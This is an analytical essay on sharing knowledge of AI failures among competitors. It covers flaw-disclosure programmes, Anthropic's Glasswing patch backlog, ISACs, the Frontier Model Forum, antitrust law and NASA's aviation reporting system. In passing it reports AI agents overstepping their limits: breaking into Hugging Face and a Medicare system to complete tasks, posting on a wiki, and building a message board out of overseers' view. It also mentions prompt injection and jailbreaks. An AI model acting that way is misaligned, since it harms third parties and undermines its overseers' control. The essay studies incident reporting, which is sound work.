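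*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a system for reporting AI flaws. It called for a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept more than security flaws, and a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules and report in good faith. A shared hub would pass each report to all the developers and deployers the flaw might affect. This would handle weaknesses shared by several systems better than separate inboxes do. However, the hub would also hold a collection of unfixed failures that attackers would want to steal, and its staff would need to judge which models each report applied to.

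OpenAI has adopted part of this. In March 2026 it launched a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts problems "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The programme covers agents that leak data, agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and prompt injection, in which text from a stranger hijacks somebody's agent. For prompt injection, OpenAI asks for text that hijacks the agent reliably. This helps its staff confirm reports but may exclude an attack, such as a fake invoice, that works once in 200 attempts. The reports go to OpenAI, so other developers learn from them only if OpenAI or the researcher publishes them.

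A more basic limit on deadlines is that someone outside the company has to know about the problem. Researchers can buy a PDF reader and attack it at home. They can test a public agent too, but most of what agents do at work appears only in private logs. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki could force the matter into the open because the agents had posted on a public website. For weeks, nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known enough about the Medicare break-in to give the company a deadline.

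### When discovery outruns repair

Coordinated disclosure also assumes that vendors can fix flaws about as fast as researchers report them. The CVE catalogue gained 93,450 records between January and 9 November 2026, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That is nearly twice the total for all of 2025. Much of the extra work falls on the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, was receiving about 70 security reports and enquiries a month by August, up from about nine, Poireault reports. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

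Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented case. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding flaws, so they could secure their software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects and reports what it finds. It publishes running totals (Anthropic, 2026), and a message archived by Openwall (2026) contains the May totals.

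| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

So the share that maintainers had patched doubled in five months, while the backlog tripled. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the totals in November (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The table also leaves out most of the candidate flaws that Anthropic's models have found. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates as of November.

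Critics count fewer fixes. Anthropic also keeps a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed, against 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed. The other entries were 193 flaws not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

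Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the total of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, while the 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Garrity writes that Anthropic added just 15 fixes between September and November. But the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found in September. Repairs were slow on either count, but they had not stopped. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is a neutral judge. Both counts leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft found with Mythos in their own products and fixed quietly.

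Each entry in the ledger begins as a fingerprint, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the full report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but if anyone later changes a word of the report, the two no longer match. The same method would suit agent incidents well. A developer could post a fingerprint of every internal incident report on the day its staff wrote it. When the developer published the report, outsiders could check that nobody had rewritten it since that day. This would have helped to settle what OpenAI knew about the wiki, and when. However, the method works only if the developer posts promptly, and Garrity found that Anthropic updated its ledger in occasional batches. A developer could also leave an incident out.

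Checking reports takes up much of the time. Anthropic says human review is what limits how many flaws it can report, and since October it has let maintainers ask for unchecked findings. Stenberg received 45 reports about curl. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. A company that used AI to search its logs for agent failures and sent every result to its competitors would probably burden them with false and exaggerated reports too.

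Late in October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws. Researchers now have to post them publicly, because handling them privately takes more time than is justified. For these flaws, curl has in effect gone back to full disclosure, this time at the maintainers' request.

A larger response is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 June. Its founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as banks and telecoms companies. They are paying for a shared response team that gives maintainers a single point of contact, so that companies that find the same flaw don't send separate reports and conflicting patches. If an important program has no active maintainer, the team will maintain it as a last resort. The announcement gives no target for how many flaws the team will fix or how quickly.

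Competitors have unusually good reasons to cooperate here. They all run the same open-source code, so a flaw in it threatens them all, and none can expect to win many customers from the others when it fails. In the formula for sharing, s is high and g is close to zero. A company that reports a flaw in somebody else's code also reveals nothing embarrassing about itself. Most agent failures, by contrast, happen to one company's product, and its rivals can profit from them.

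The fixes end up in the public version of each program, but some organisations may get them earlier than others. Akrites promises to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can strike, and one of its founders, the bank JPMorganChase, wants fixes to reach systems in use before attackers can exploit a disclosure. If that means advance notice for some organisations, knowledge of a flaw would be a club good for a few days or weeks and a public good afterwards.

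## Private exchanges among competitors, from bank security to the Frontier Model Forum

Banks have warned each other about hackers since 1999 through a private exchange, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), and many other industries now have ISACs too. The warnings are a club good, available only to members. AI developers have a much smaller group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members agreed in 2025 to share some of what they know about the risks of their models.

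### How banks warn each other

FS-ISAC's members are thousands of banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms in dozens of countries. Each pays an annual fee that rises with its size. In return, its security staff receive alerts, talk to their counterparts at other firms and practise responding to attacks with them.

Suppose a bank discovers that criminals are emailing its staff fake invoices that install spyware. It sends FS-ISAC the sender's address and a description of the file and what the spyware does. The bank can attach its name or report anonymously. Other members who see the warning can block the address the same day.

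The bank also decides how far its warning may travel. FS-ISAC uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels common among security teams. In the standard version, the labels mean roughly this:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, plus the organisation's clients if they need to know |
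| Green | The wider community, such as other banks, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A company that sells refund agents might label a warning amber, so that its competitors could alert the shops that use their agents. The labels depend largely on trust. If a bank leaks an amber warning, other banks may stop sharing information with it.

Bank warnings score well in the formula for sharing with a competitor. The criminals will probably try the same invoice on the next bank, so a warning does a lot to prevent incidents there (d is high). It describes somebody else's crime, and an anonymous one doesn't embarrass the bank that sent it, so c is low. But members that never contribute receive the same alerts as those that do, so r is small.

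### The law that protects sharing

Before 2015, company lawyers in almost every industry advised against sharing information about cyberattacks. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, recalls that they feared lawsuits and antitrust cases, and that the fear inhibited sharing even where the risk wasn't real. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies had announced that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to be a problem. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies four main protections:

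- **Liability.** The Act shields companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors don't break antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats and defences.
- **Public records.** Nobody can use a freedom-of-information request to get what a company has shared with the government under the Act.
- **Regulation.** Federal, state and local regulators can't use that information against the company.

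Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists the sections of the law that provide each protection. Companies get the strongest shield against lawsuits if they use channels that the Department of Homeland Security has designated, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Safe Harbor at Risk as September 2025 Deadline Nears* lists several obligations for companies, including marking the information correctly and making a reasonable effort to remove personal details that other companies don't need.

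As of early December 2026, the Act is in force, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It has already lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026)). Thirty-five business groups have asked Congress for a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. The House version contains one, but the Senate version doesn't (Starks' *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026)).

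Hardly anyone in Congress objects to the sharing itself, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, won't support a long extension without a provision to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Companies therefore can't tell whether their protection will last.

The lapses are a rough test of how much the protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange information about attackers, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. But his members already knew and trusted each other. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, and it could do the same to an exchange for agent failures, which would also be new.

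It's also unclear how much of that exchange the Act would protect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act, which was written to deal with attacks, doesn't specifically mention AI. Hugging Face's evidence of how OpenAI's agents got in would probably qualify, because it describes an intrusion. OpenAI's knowledge of why the agents did it less clearly qualifies. Information about a refund agent that misreads its instructions and overpays a customer may not qualify, because the error isn't an attack.

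Daniel thinks a good lawyer could argue that the present definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but he'd still like Congress to update them. Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, were more worried. They named uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times.

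### The government's automated exchange

The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs a free exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing. A participant signs an agreement and connects its security equipment to a government server. The server then automatically sends it indicators, which are signs of an attack such as the address of a malicious website. Participants can choose to send indicators back.

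The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of participants in CISA's threat-sharing service had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period (FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*).

If every participant had contributed equally, losing 56% of them would have cut the number of indicators by 56%, not 93%. The number of indicators per remaining participant fell by about 84%, so one or more very large contributors had probably left. CISA partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped sharing. The Congressional Research Service notes that most of the exchange's indicators come from government agencies, so the 93% fall is poor evidence that companies began to hoard.

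The loss of participants is more telling. The inspector general criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep them. The report also attributed the loss to concerns about the agency's own security, which the Washington Times (2024) emphasised. A company has good reason to be wary of connecting its equipment to a server it doesn't trust.

This all happened while the 2015 Act was in force. Legal protection lowered c, but participants gained nothing by contributing, since they got the same feed either way. A year later, the inspector general found that the agency had met the Act's requirements but still had no final plan for running the exchange if the Act expired (DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025)).

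An automated feed would work well for sharing some control know-how, such as the address of a website that hijacks agents. It would be much less useful for explaining why an agent ignored its instructions, because another company would need the background to the failure and probably a chance to ask questions.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a nonprofit funded by its members, and part of its job from the beginning was to help them share information about risks. Experts and lawyers from the member companies first spent about a year working out what they could share and how to protect themselves legally.

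All six signed an agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. The examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
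- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in making biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary. Before the agreement, the Forum tested the idea with briefings on work its members were publishing, including several jailbreaks Anthropic had found. The briefings gave competitors a helpful introduction to this work but did not reveal any secrets.

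The Frontier Model Forum's one-year update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on prompts that could serve either research or an attack. It planned to let other AI companies take part, starting with a trial.

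The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) explains the group's rules in more detail and lists nine permitted uses for information members receive, such as improving safeguards, monitoring, tests and incident response plans. FS-ISAC's labels control who may see a warning, whereas the Forum also controls what a recipient may do with it. If OpenAI told Google about a new jailbreak, Google could train Gemini to resist it but couldn't use the information to win OpenAI's customers.

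That makes disclosure less risky for OpenAI if Google obeys the rule, but nobody outside Google could easily check whether it does. Safety is also hard to separate from commerce, because an agent that resists hijacking is both safer and easier to sell.

### Agents that misbehave without instructions

The published categories fit attacks on models better than they fit misbehaviour by models. The table shows how they apply to several things a member might learn. Members may have fuller, unpublished definitions.

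| What a member learns | Does it fit a category? |
|---|---|
| A certain phrase makes agents ignore their safeguards | Yes, as a vulnerability |
| A criminal group is trying to get into a developer's models | Yes, as a threat |
| A new model can break into well-defended companies | Yes, as a capability of concern |
| Agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack | The hacking skill fits; their reasons fit less clearly |
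| Staff let a test continue after an alarm about agents' messages | Probably not |
| A refund agent sometimes pays the same customer twice | Almost certainly not |

The fourth row is the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the company hadn't instructed its agents to target Hugging Face. The breach showed the agents' capabilities. It also showed what they tended to do when a task was impossible, which other developers needed to know at least as much.

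A broad reading of the first category would cover this too, because an agent that hacks a company to cheat on an exam has a weakness that compromises its "intended functionality", in the Forum's words. But all the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities involve someone attacking the model, so a cautious lawyer at a member company could easily conclude that misbehaviour without an attacker isn't covered.

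In its May brief, the Forum argues that voluntary sharing works better than compulsory reporting for near misses and other worrying signals. About two weeks later, OpenAI's staff noticed that agents had built themselves a message board, a very good example of such a signal. OpenAI may have told the Forum's other members at the time, but neither it nor the Forum seems to have said so publicly.

The Forum sensibly keeps the categories narrow because it wants to connect people who work on the same risk and worries that wider sharing would bury them in material of little value, as can happen when a project like curl receives a flood of poor bug reports. However, narrow categories work badly for risks that nobody anticipated. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same weakness in the safety policies of 12 AI companies, which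 concentrated on known dangers such as biological weapons. Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

The permitted uses, however, would pose no difficulty, because they include improving monitors and planning for incidents, which is what a competitor would want to do with a report about misbehaving agents. The members would only need to add a fourth category for cases in which a model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted.

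### A common enemy

Members had less trouble sharing information when others were copying their models. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation".

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a better one. It has many legitimate uses, and companies often do it with their own models. It becomes adversarial when, for example, a competitor collects a huge number of answers from Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms and uses them to train its own model. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that a copy made this way gains the original's abilities without its safeguards (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection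 Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

Suppose Anthropic notices that thousands of accounts are asking Claude suspiciously similar questions, and blocks them. The copier can move on to ChatGPT the next day. A warning would help OpenAI spot the same pattern, so d is high. Anthropic also gains little if the copier succeeds there, because the resulting model will compete with Claude as well as with ChatGPT. So s is high and g is low. And because Anthropic is the victim, the warning is much less embarrassing than admitting that its agents have hacked someone.

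Distillation doesn't clearly fit the Forum's categories either. Someone copying a model this way may be a paying customer who sends too many queries, though breaking the terms of service arguably makes the access unauthorised. Daniel wants Congress to add distillation to the 2015 Act's definitions, so he evidently doesn't think the law is clear on this. The companies shared information about distillation anyway, so they could probably share information about misbehaving agents too if they wanted to.

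Sharing worked for banks under these same conditions, with an outside attacker moving from one victim to the next. Prompt injection follows the same pattern, and the Forum could handle it well. Sharing reports of an agent that misbehaves on its own is harder, because the developer has to admit a fault in its own product.

### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside the Forum can tell how much its members share. The one-year update doesn't include the number of reports, the names of the companies that sent them or a specific improvement that followed. Felstead found "very few public details" about how the sharing works. The Forum has good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, but it could publish the number of reports in each category, and how many came from the most and least active members, without helping attackers.

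The most thorough attempt to score such promises from outside is Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the US government, and one was to share information about risks. Wang and colleagues broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. Four of the questions concerned sharing:

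- Does the company share information with other companies?
- Does it share information with governments?
- Does it have a forum or other mechanism for sharing?
- Does that forum share information about risks?

Across all 30 questions, the average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. The Forum's six members took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

The evidence does not show that belonging to the Forum makes companies keep their promises. Its members are large developers under heavy public scrutiny, and two of the four questions on sharing are only about having a forum. The evidence also stops at the end of 2024, three months before the members signed their agreement. A low score may mean only that a company published nothing, since Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and news reports. They recommend that companies making public promises also publish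 what they did to keep them, in a form others can verify.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written safety policies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that matched the best existing policy on each criterion would have scored 54%. All of these policies were public, but the companies mostly hadn't copied each other, perhaps because keeping the extra commitments would take much more work.

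GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that independent research and public disclosures, not official reporting schemes, revealed the agent incidents of 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's job isn't to inform the public, so its silence doesn't prove that it failed. But the silence leaves outsiders unable to tell whether its members are actively sharing information.

### Antitrust fears

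AI companies often cite antitrust law as a reason for caution. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

Most sharing of control know-how would probably survive antitrust review, because courts would judge it under the rule of reason. If two companies tell each other that agents split refunds across sessions, customers get better agents and neither company has agreed to charge more. The risk grows when the information is commercially sensitive. A company that explains how much monitoring adds to the cost of each refund has told its competitor something about its prices. An agreement to stop developing a dangerous type of model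 until it's safe would be riskier still, because a court could see it as an agreement to limit supply.

The US government made the rules less clear in December 2024 by withdrawing its guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests several ways to reassure companies:

1. Congress could extend the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption to risks from advanced AI.
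2. Congress could amend a law that already favours joint research. Under that law, a company that loses a case may have to pay only the actual damage, not three times as much.
3. The antitrust agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research.
4. Companies could describe a particular plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it objects. This needs no new law, but it's more work for the companies.

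In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law may explain this, but companies also have commercial reasons not to show a competitor an unreleased model.

There are good reasons to doubt that antitrust law is the main obstacle. The Forum's members set up an exchange that they consider lawful, and used it when copying threatened their business. Antitrust law also has little to do with publishing, because it targets agreements between companies, and a developer that describes an agent's failure on its own website has made no agreement. Antitrust fears might explain why OpenAI didn't contact Google about the message board, but not why it kept quiet about the German wiki until outside researchers found the posts.

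A broad antitrust exemption would also carry risks. The leading developers are already few and powerful, and a private meeting about safety could turn into one about prices or release dates. An exemption that covered only descriptions of failures and safeguards would allow most of the sharing that is needed, with less risk.

### Proposals for an AI ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among critical industries. Experts seem to like the idea. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked trusted systems for sharing threats, incidents and lessons second among possible projects in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's researchers disclose that they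 work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from the recommendations.

The government's own efforts have been scattered. In July 2026 it announced a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information on software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). In August a report urged the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). Yet by November the White House had an AI task force that did not include CISA. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that CISA's absence could make it hard for the group to work with critical industries.

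Meserole asked Congress to build on existing exchanges, including the ISACs and the Forum. That would be quicker than creating new ones, but neither the ISACs nor the Forum is quite suited to agent failures. ISACs have many deployers as members and long experience of handling secrets, but they mostly deal with attackers. The Forum includes the developers but no online shops or hospitals, which see how agents behave at work.

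Anonymity would also be harder to provide for developers than for banks. Nobody can guess which of thousands of banks sent a report, but when one of six developers describes an agent that misbehaved, the other five may recognise the agent from its tools or writing style. The staff of an AI ISAC could avoid this by rewriting failures as test tasks, as Uber did. A competitor could then run a task on its own agents without knowing whose agent had failed first.

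Letting deployers in would make anonymity easier, because an online shop's report would be one among thousands. But the members would be strangers to each other, which makes free-riding more likely. One solution is a small group for developers inside a larger exchange for everyone, with staff who pass lessons between the two. The proposed SAFE exchange is a more open alternative.

Whoever runs an AI ISAC will also have to keep it separate from the reports that companies must send to regulators. The Forum warns that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a problem can trigger a legal duty to report it. The 2015 Act partly addresses this by stopping regulators from using what companies share with the government, but it was written for cyberattacks and might not cover a refund agent's mistake.

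## Confidential incident reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud and turbulence. When the plane was about 44 miles out, a controller cleared the crew for the approach without giving them a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet at once, which was safe only much closer to the runway. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, and everyone on board died.

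Linda Connell, in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, calls the crash "an accident waiting to happen". Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported this through an anonymous programme that United had started that year. United warned its own pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control. But other airlines heard nothing. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), nobody had an accepted way to get such a warning to the whole industry.

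United spoke to FAA staff at Dulles, decided that a notice to its own crews was enough, and made no recommendations to the FAA. It doesn't seem to have been guarding a commercial advantage. TWA already knew that pilots and controllers might interpret such clearances differently, and had warned the FAA in 1970 that the results could be disastrous. But it didn't know that this ambiguity had just nearly killed a crew at Dulles.

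Witnesses told accident investigators that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. The FAA announced a confidential reporting programme in May 1975 and agreed that August that NASA, the US space agency, would run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports, and its staff sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards. According to Billings, a NASA scientist, 108 of these had received replies, and action was under way on 70.

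### From the cockpit to an alert

Suppose an airline pilot misunderstands a clearance today, descends too early and lands safely. A report about it would go through these steps:

1. The pilot spends about half an hour describing what happened, including the mistake. Many pilots do this in their own airline's reporting system, which forwards a copy to NASA.
2. NASA's staff check whether the report describes a crime, an accident or an urgent hazard.
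3. An analyst contacts the pilot if anything is unclear. NASA then stamps the part of the form that has the pilot's name on it and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. The analyst removes anything else that could identify the pilot, even indirectly.
5. If the approach looks dangerous, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA.

NASA may also publish the anonymous account in its public database or newsletter, where competing airlines can read it. The lesson is then a public good. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert and doesn't check whether they do. Connell explains that NASA deliberately stays out of such matters because people might report less if it seemed to take sides.

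The system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since it began, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and NASA issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert still help researchers look for patterns.

The system is also cheap to run. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected to process about 126,000 aviation reports a year at a cost of about $3m, or $24 each. It expected airlines to forward about 107,000 of them. So most reports now reach NASA through companies that compete with each other, though the system began as a way for individuals to speak up.

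### What the pilot gains

Pilots have reason not to report their mistakes to the FAA, because it can suspend their licences. They can report instead to NASA, which has no such power. The FAA funds the reporting system but doesn't learn who wrote a report unless it involves an accident or a crime. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), no reporter's confidentiality has been breached while NASA has run the system.

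The FAA also promises not to use the reports as evidence against pilots. If it hears about a mistake from somebody else, such as a controller, it can still record a violation. But a pilot who reported the mistake in time can usually avoid a penalty by showing the receipt for the report.

| What the pilot reports | What NASA does with the name | Can the FAA still fine or suspend the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
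| An accidental violation, within 10 days | Returns it and keeps no copy | No, unless the FAA found another violation in the past five years or the pilot proves unqualified or incompetent |
| The same violation, three weeks later | Returns it and keeps no copy | Yes, if it learns of the violation elsewhere |
| A deliberate violation that isn't a crime | Returns it and keeps no copy | Yes, if it learns of the violation elsewhere |
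| An accident | Passes it to the FAA and accident investigators | Yes |
| A crime | Passes it to the FAA and the Justice Department | Yes |

The 10 days start when the pilot notices the mistake, or should have noticed it. The Linux Foundation cites NASA's system as an example in its proposal for an AI incident exchange, but wrongly describes it as a way to analyse flight accidents. The system excludes accidents, which already have their own investigators, and is meant to collect near misses that nobody else would hear about.

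This arrangement gets around free-riding because any pilot can read the newsletter, but only a pilot who files a report gets the receipt. The receipt is the *r* in the formula for sharing with a competitor. It goes to the pilot, who decides whether to report and has little reason to care whether a rival airline also benefits.

### What voluntary reports can't show

NASA receives several thousand reports a year of planes straying from their assigned altitude. NASA admits that these could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction, so no one can calculate a rate from the reports. One area may appear to have more near collisions than another only because more of its pilots have heard of the reporting system.

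The growth in reports also cannot show that flying has become more dangerous. The monthly total was 2,568 in March 1996 and had more than tripled by February 2026, but airlines began forwarding reports electronically during that period.

People also choose which incidents to report. Immunity matters most to a pilot who expects the FAA to find out about a mistake, so the reports probably overrepresent mistakes that someone else could see. Some jobs are barely represented, such as mechanics, who sent only 260 of the February reports, about 3%. NASA doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

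An AI company that counted its engineers' reports would have the same problems. If one company's staff reported 50 agent failures and another's reported five, the first might have worse agents or just more honest staff.

### Pooling the airlines' data

Airlines can calculate rates from another source, the data their planes record on ordinary flights. An airline can work out, for instance, how many landings in every thousand began with too steep a descent. But a single airline may have too few flights into a particular airport to notice a problem there.

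In October 2007 the FAA and seven airlines began combining such data with staff reports, radar tracks and weather records. The project, called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), now has more than 220 participating operators, including 45 commercial airlines. The members promise to use each other's sensitive data only for safety. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, analyses the data, and the members agree on which questions it may ask of the data, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

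Since 2010, each airline has also been able to compare itself with an anonymous average. An airline can find out that its planes set off more terrain warnings than average without learning which competitors do better. With a similar system, a company that runs refund agents could learn that they make twice as many wrong payments as average without seeing other companies' logs.

One of the first ASIAS studies examined terrain warnings, which alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground. It led to three new safety measures in 2009. In 2014, airlines adopted measures based entirely on ASIAS data, before any accident or incident had drawn attention to the problem they addressed. At Denver, the data helped identify a risk of collision between planes approaching parallel runways. After about a decade of work, the FAA responded in 2022 by angling one approach away from the other.

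### Agreeing on what to fix

A separate group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), decides which measures to adopt. The government and industry set it up in 1997, after 13 major accidents on US airlines killed 841 people in 30 months. Its members include airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA, and they send officials senior enough to commit their organisations. Joining is voluntary, but members are expected to support whatever the group agrees. They can't pass on sensitive data without its owner's permission.

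Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst, described the method in AeroSafety World (2007). CAST's first team studied ten accidents in which crews had flown working planes into the ground, as the TWA crew did. For each accident, the team wrote out the chain of events and listed what might have interrupted it. The team produced 106 ideas and scored each on how well it would work. A second team assessed whether the ideas were affordable and practical, and reduced them to eight projects.

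CAST's goal was to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. To measure progress, its analysts weighted each past accident by severity and estimated how much of the total weight the new measures would remove. In an invented example, one accident killed everyone on board (a weight of 1) and another killed a tenth of those on board (0.1). If the measures had an 80% chance of preventing the first and a 10% chance of preventing the second, they would remove 0.81 from the total weight of 1.1, or about 74%.

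CAST's actual estimate for 2007 was 73%. This is a judgement about how past accidents would have gone with the new measures in place, not a count of lives saved. CAST also estimated that the measures would cost $540m over 13 years and save more than $670m a year. The programme would have been good value even if the savings had been far smaller.

### How much did sharing help?

The better-known figure is an 83% fall in the fatality risk of US commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. MITRE credits CAST with all of a similar fall, but the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* attributes the 83% fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Those other causes matter a great deal. For example, AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, lists ground proximity warning systems among the changes that followed the TWA crash.

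Even CAST's part of the fall wasn't all due to sharing confidential information. Its first team worked from official accident reports, which airlines had no choice about. ASIAS began only in October 2007, too late to explain much of the improvement. NASA's system had been running for about 20 years when the accidents of the mid-1990s happened. Its reports may have prevented other accidents, but NASA concedes that nobody can know how many.

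Airline accidents are also so rare that one or two can change a year's figures substantially. According to industry figures in InTravel Report (2026), the worldwide fatality risk rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, and two crashes accounted for more than 77% of the deaths on board. The figures also depend on how risk is measured, and Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, found no consensus on how to do that for flying. Some people count fatal accidents per flight, and others count them per hour in the air.

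The best evidence for sharing comes from cases like Denver, where each step from the pooled data to the new approach can be traced. These cases show that sharing can remove a hazard, but not by what percentage it improves safety overall.

### Would this work for AI agents?

Pilots report incidents partly to protect their licences. Engineers who supervise AI agents don't need a licence, and a mistake by an AI agent that handles refunds may not break any rule that a regulator enforces, so immunity from regulators would often be of little use to these engineers. They have more reason to fear being fired or sued for revealing company secrets.

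AI companies could protect staff who report incidents by signing an agreement like the one in NASA's smaller reporting system for railway workers. Railways that take part agree that workers who report will be protected from discipline at work as well as from fines. But a pilot can describe a near miss from memory, whereas an AI engineer may need to attach logs that belong to the company. The company would then have to let staff share those logs with a neutral analyst, as well as talk to one by phone.

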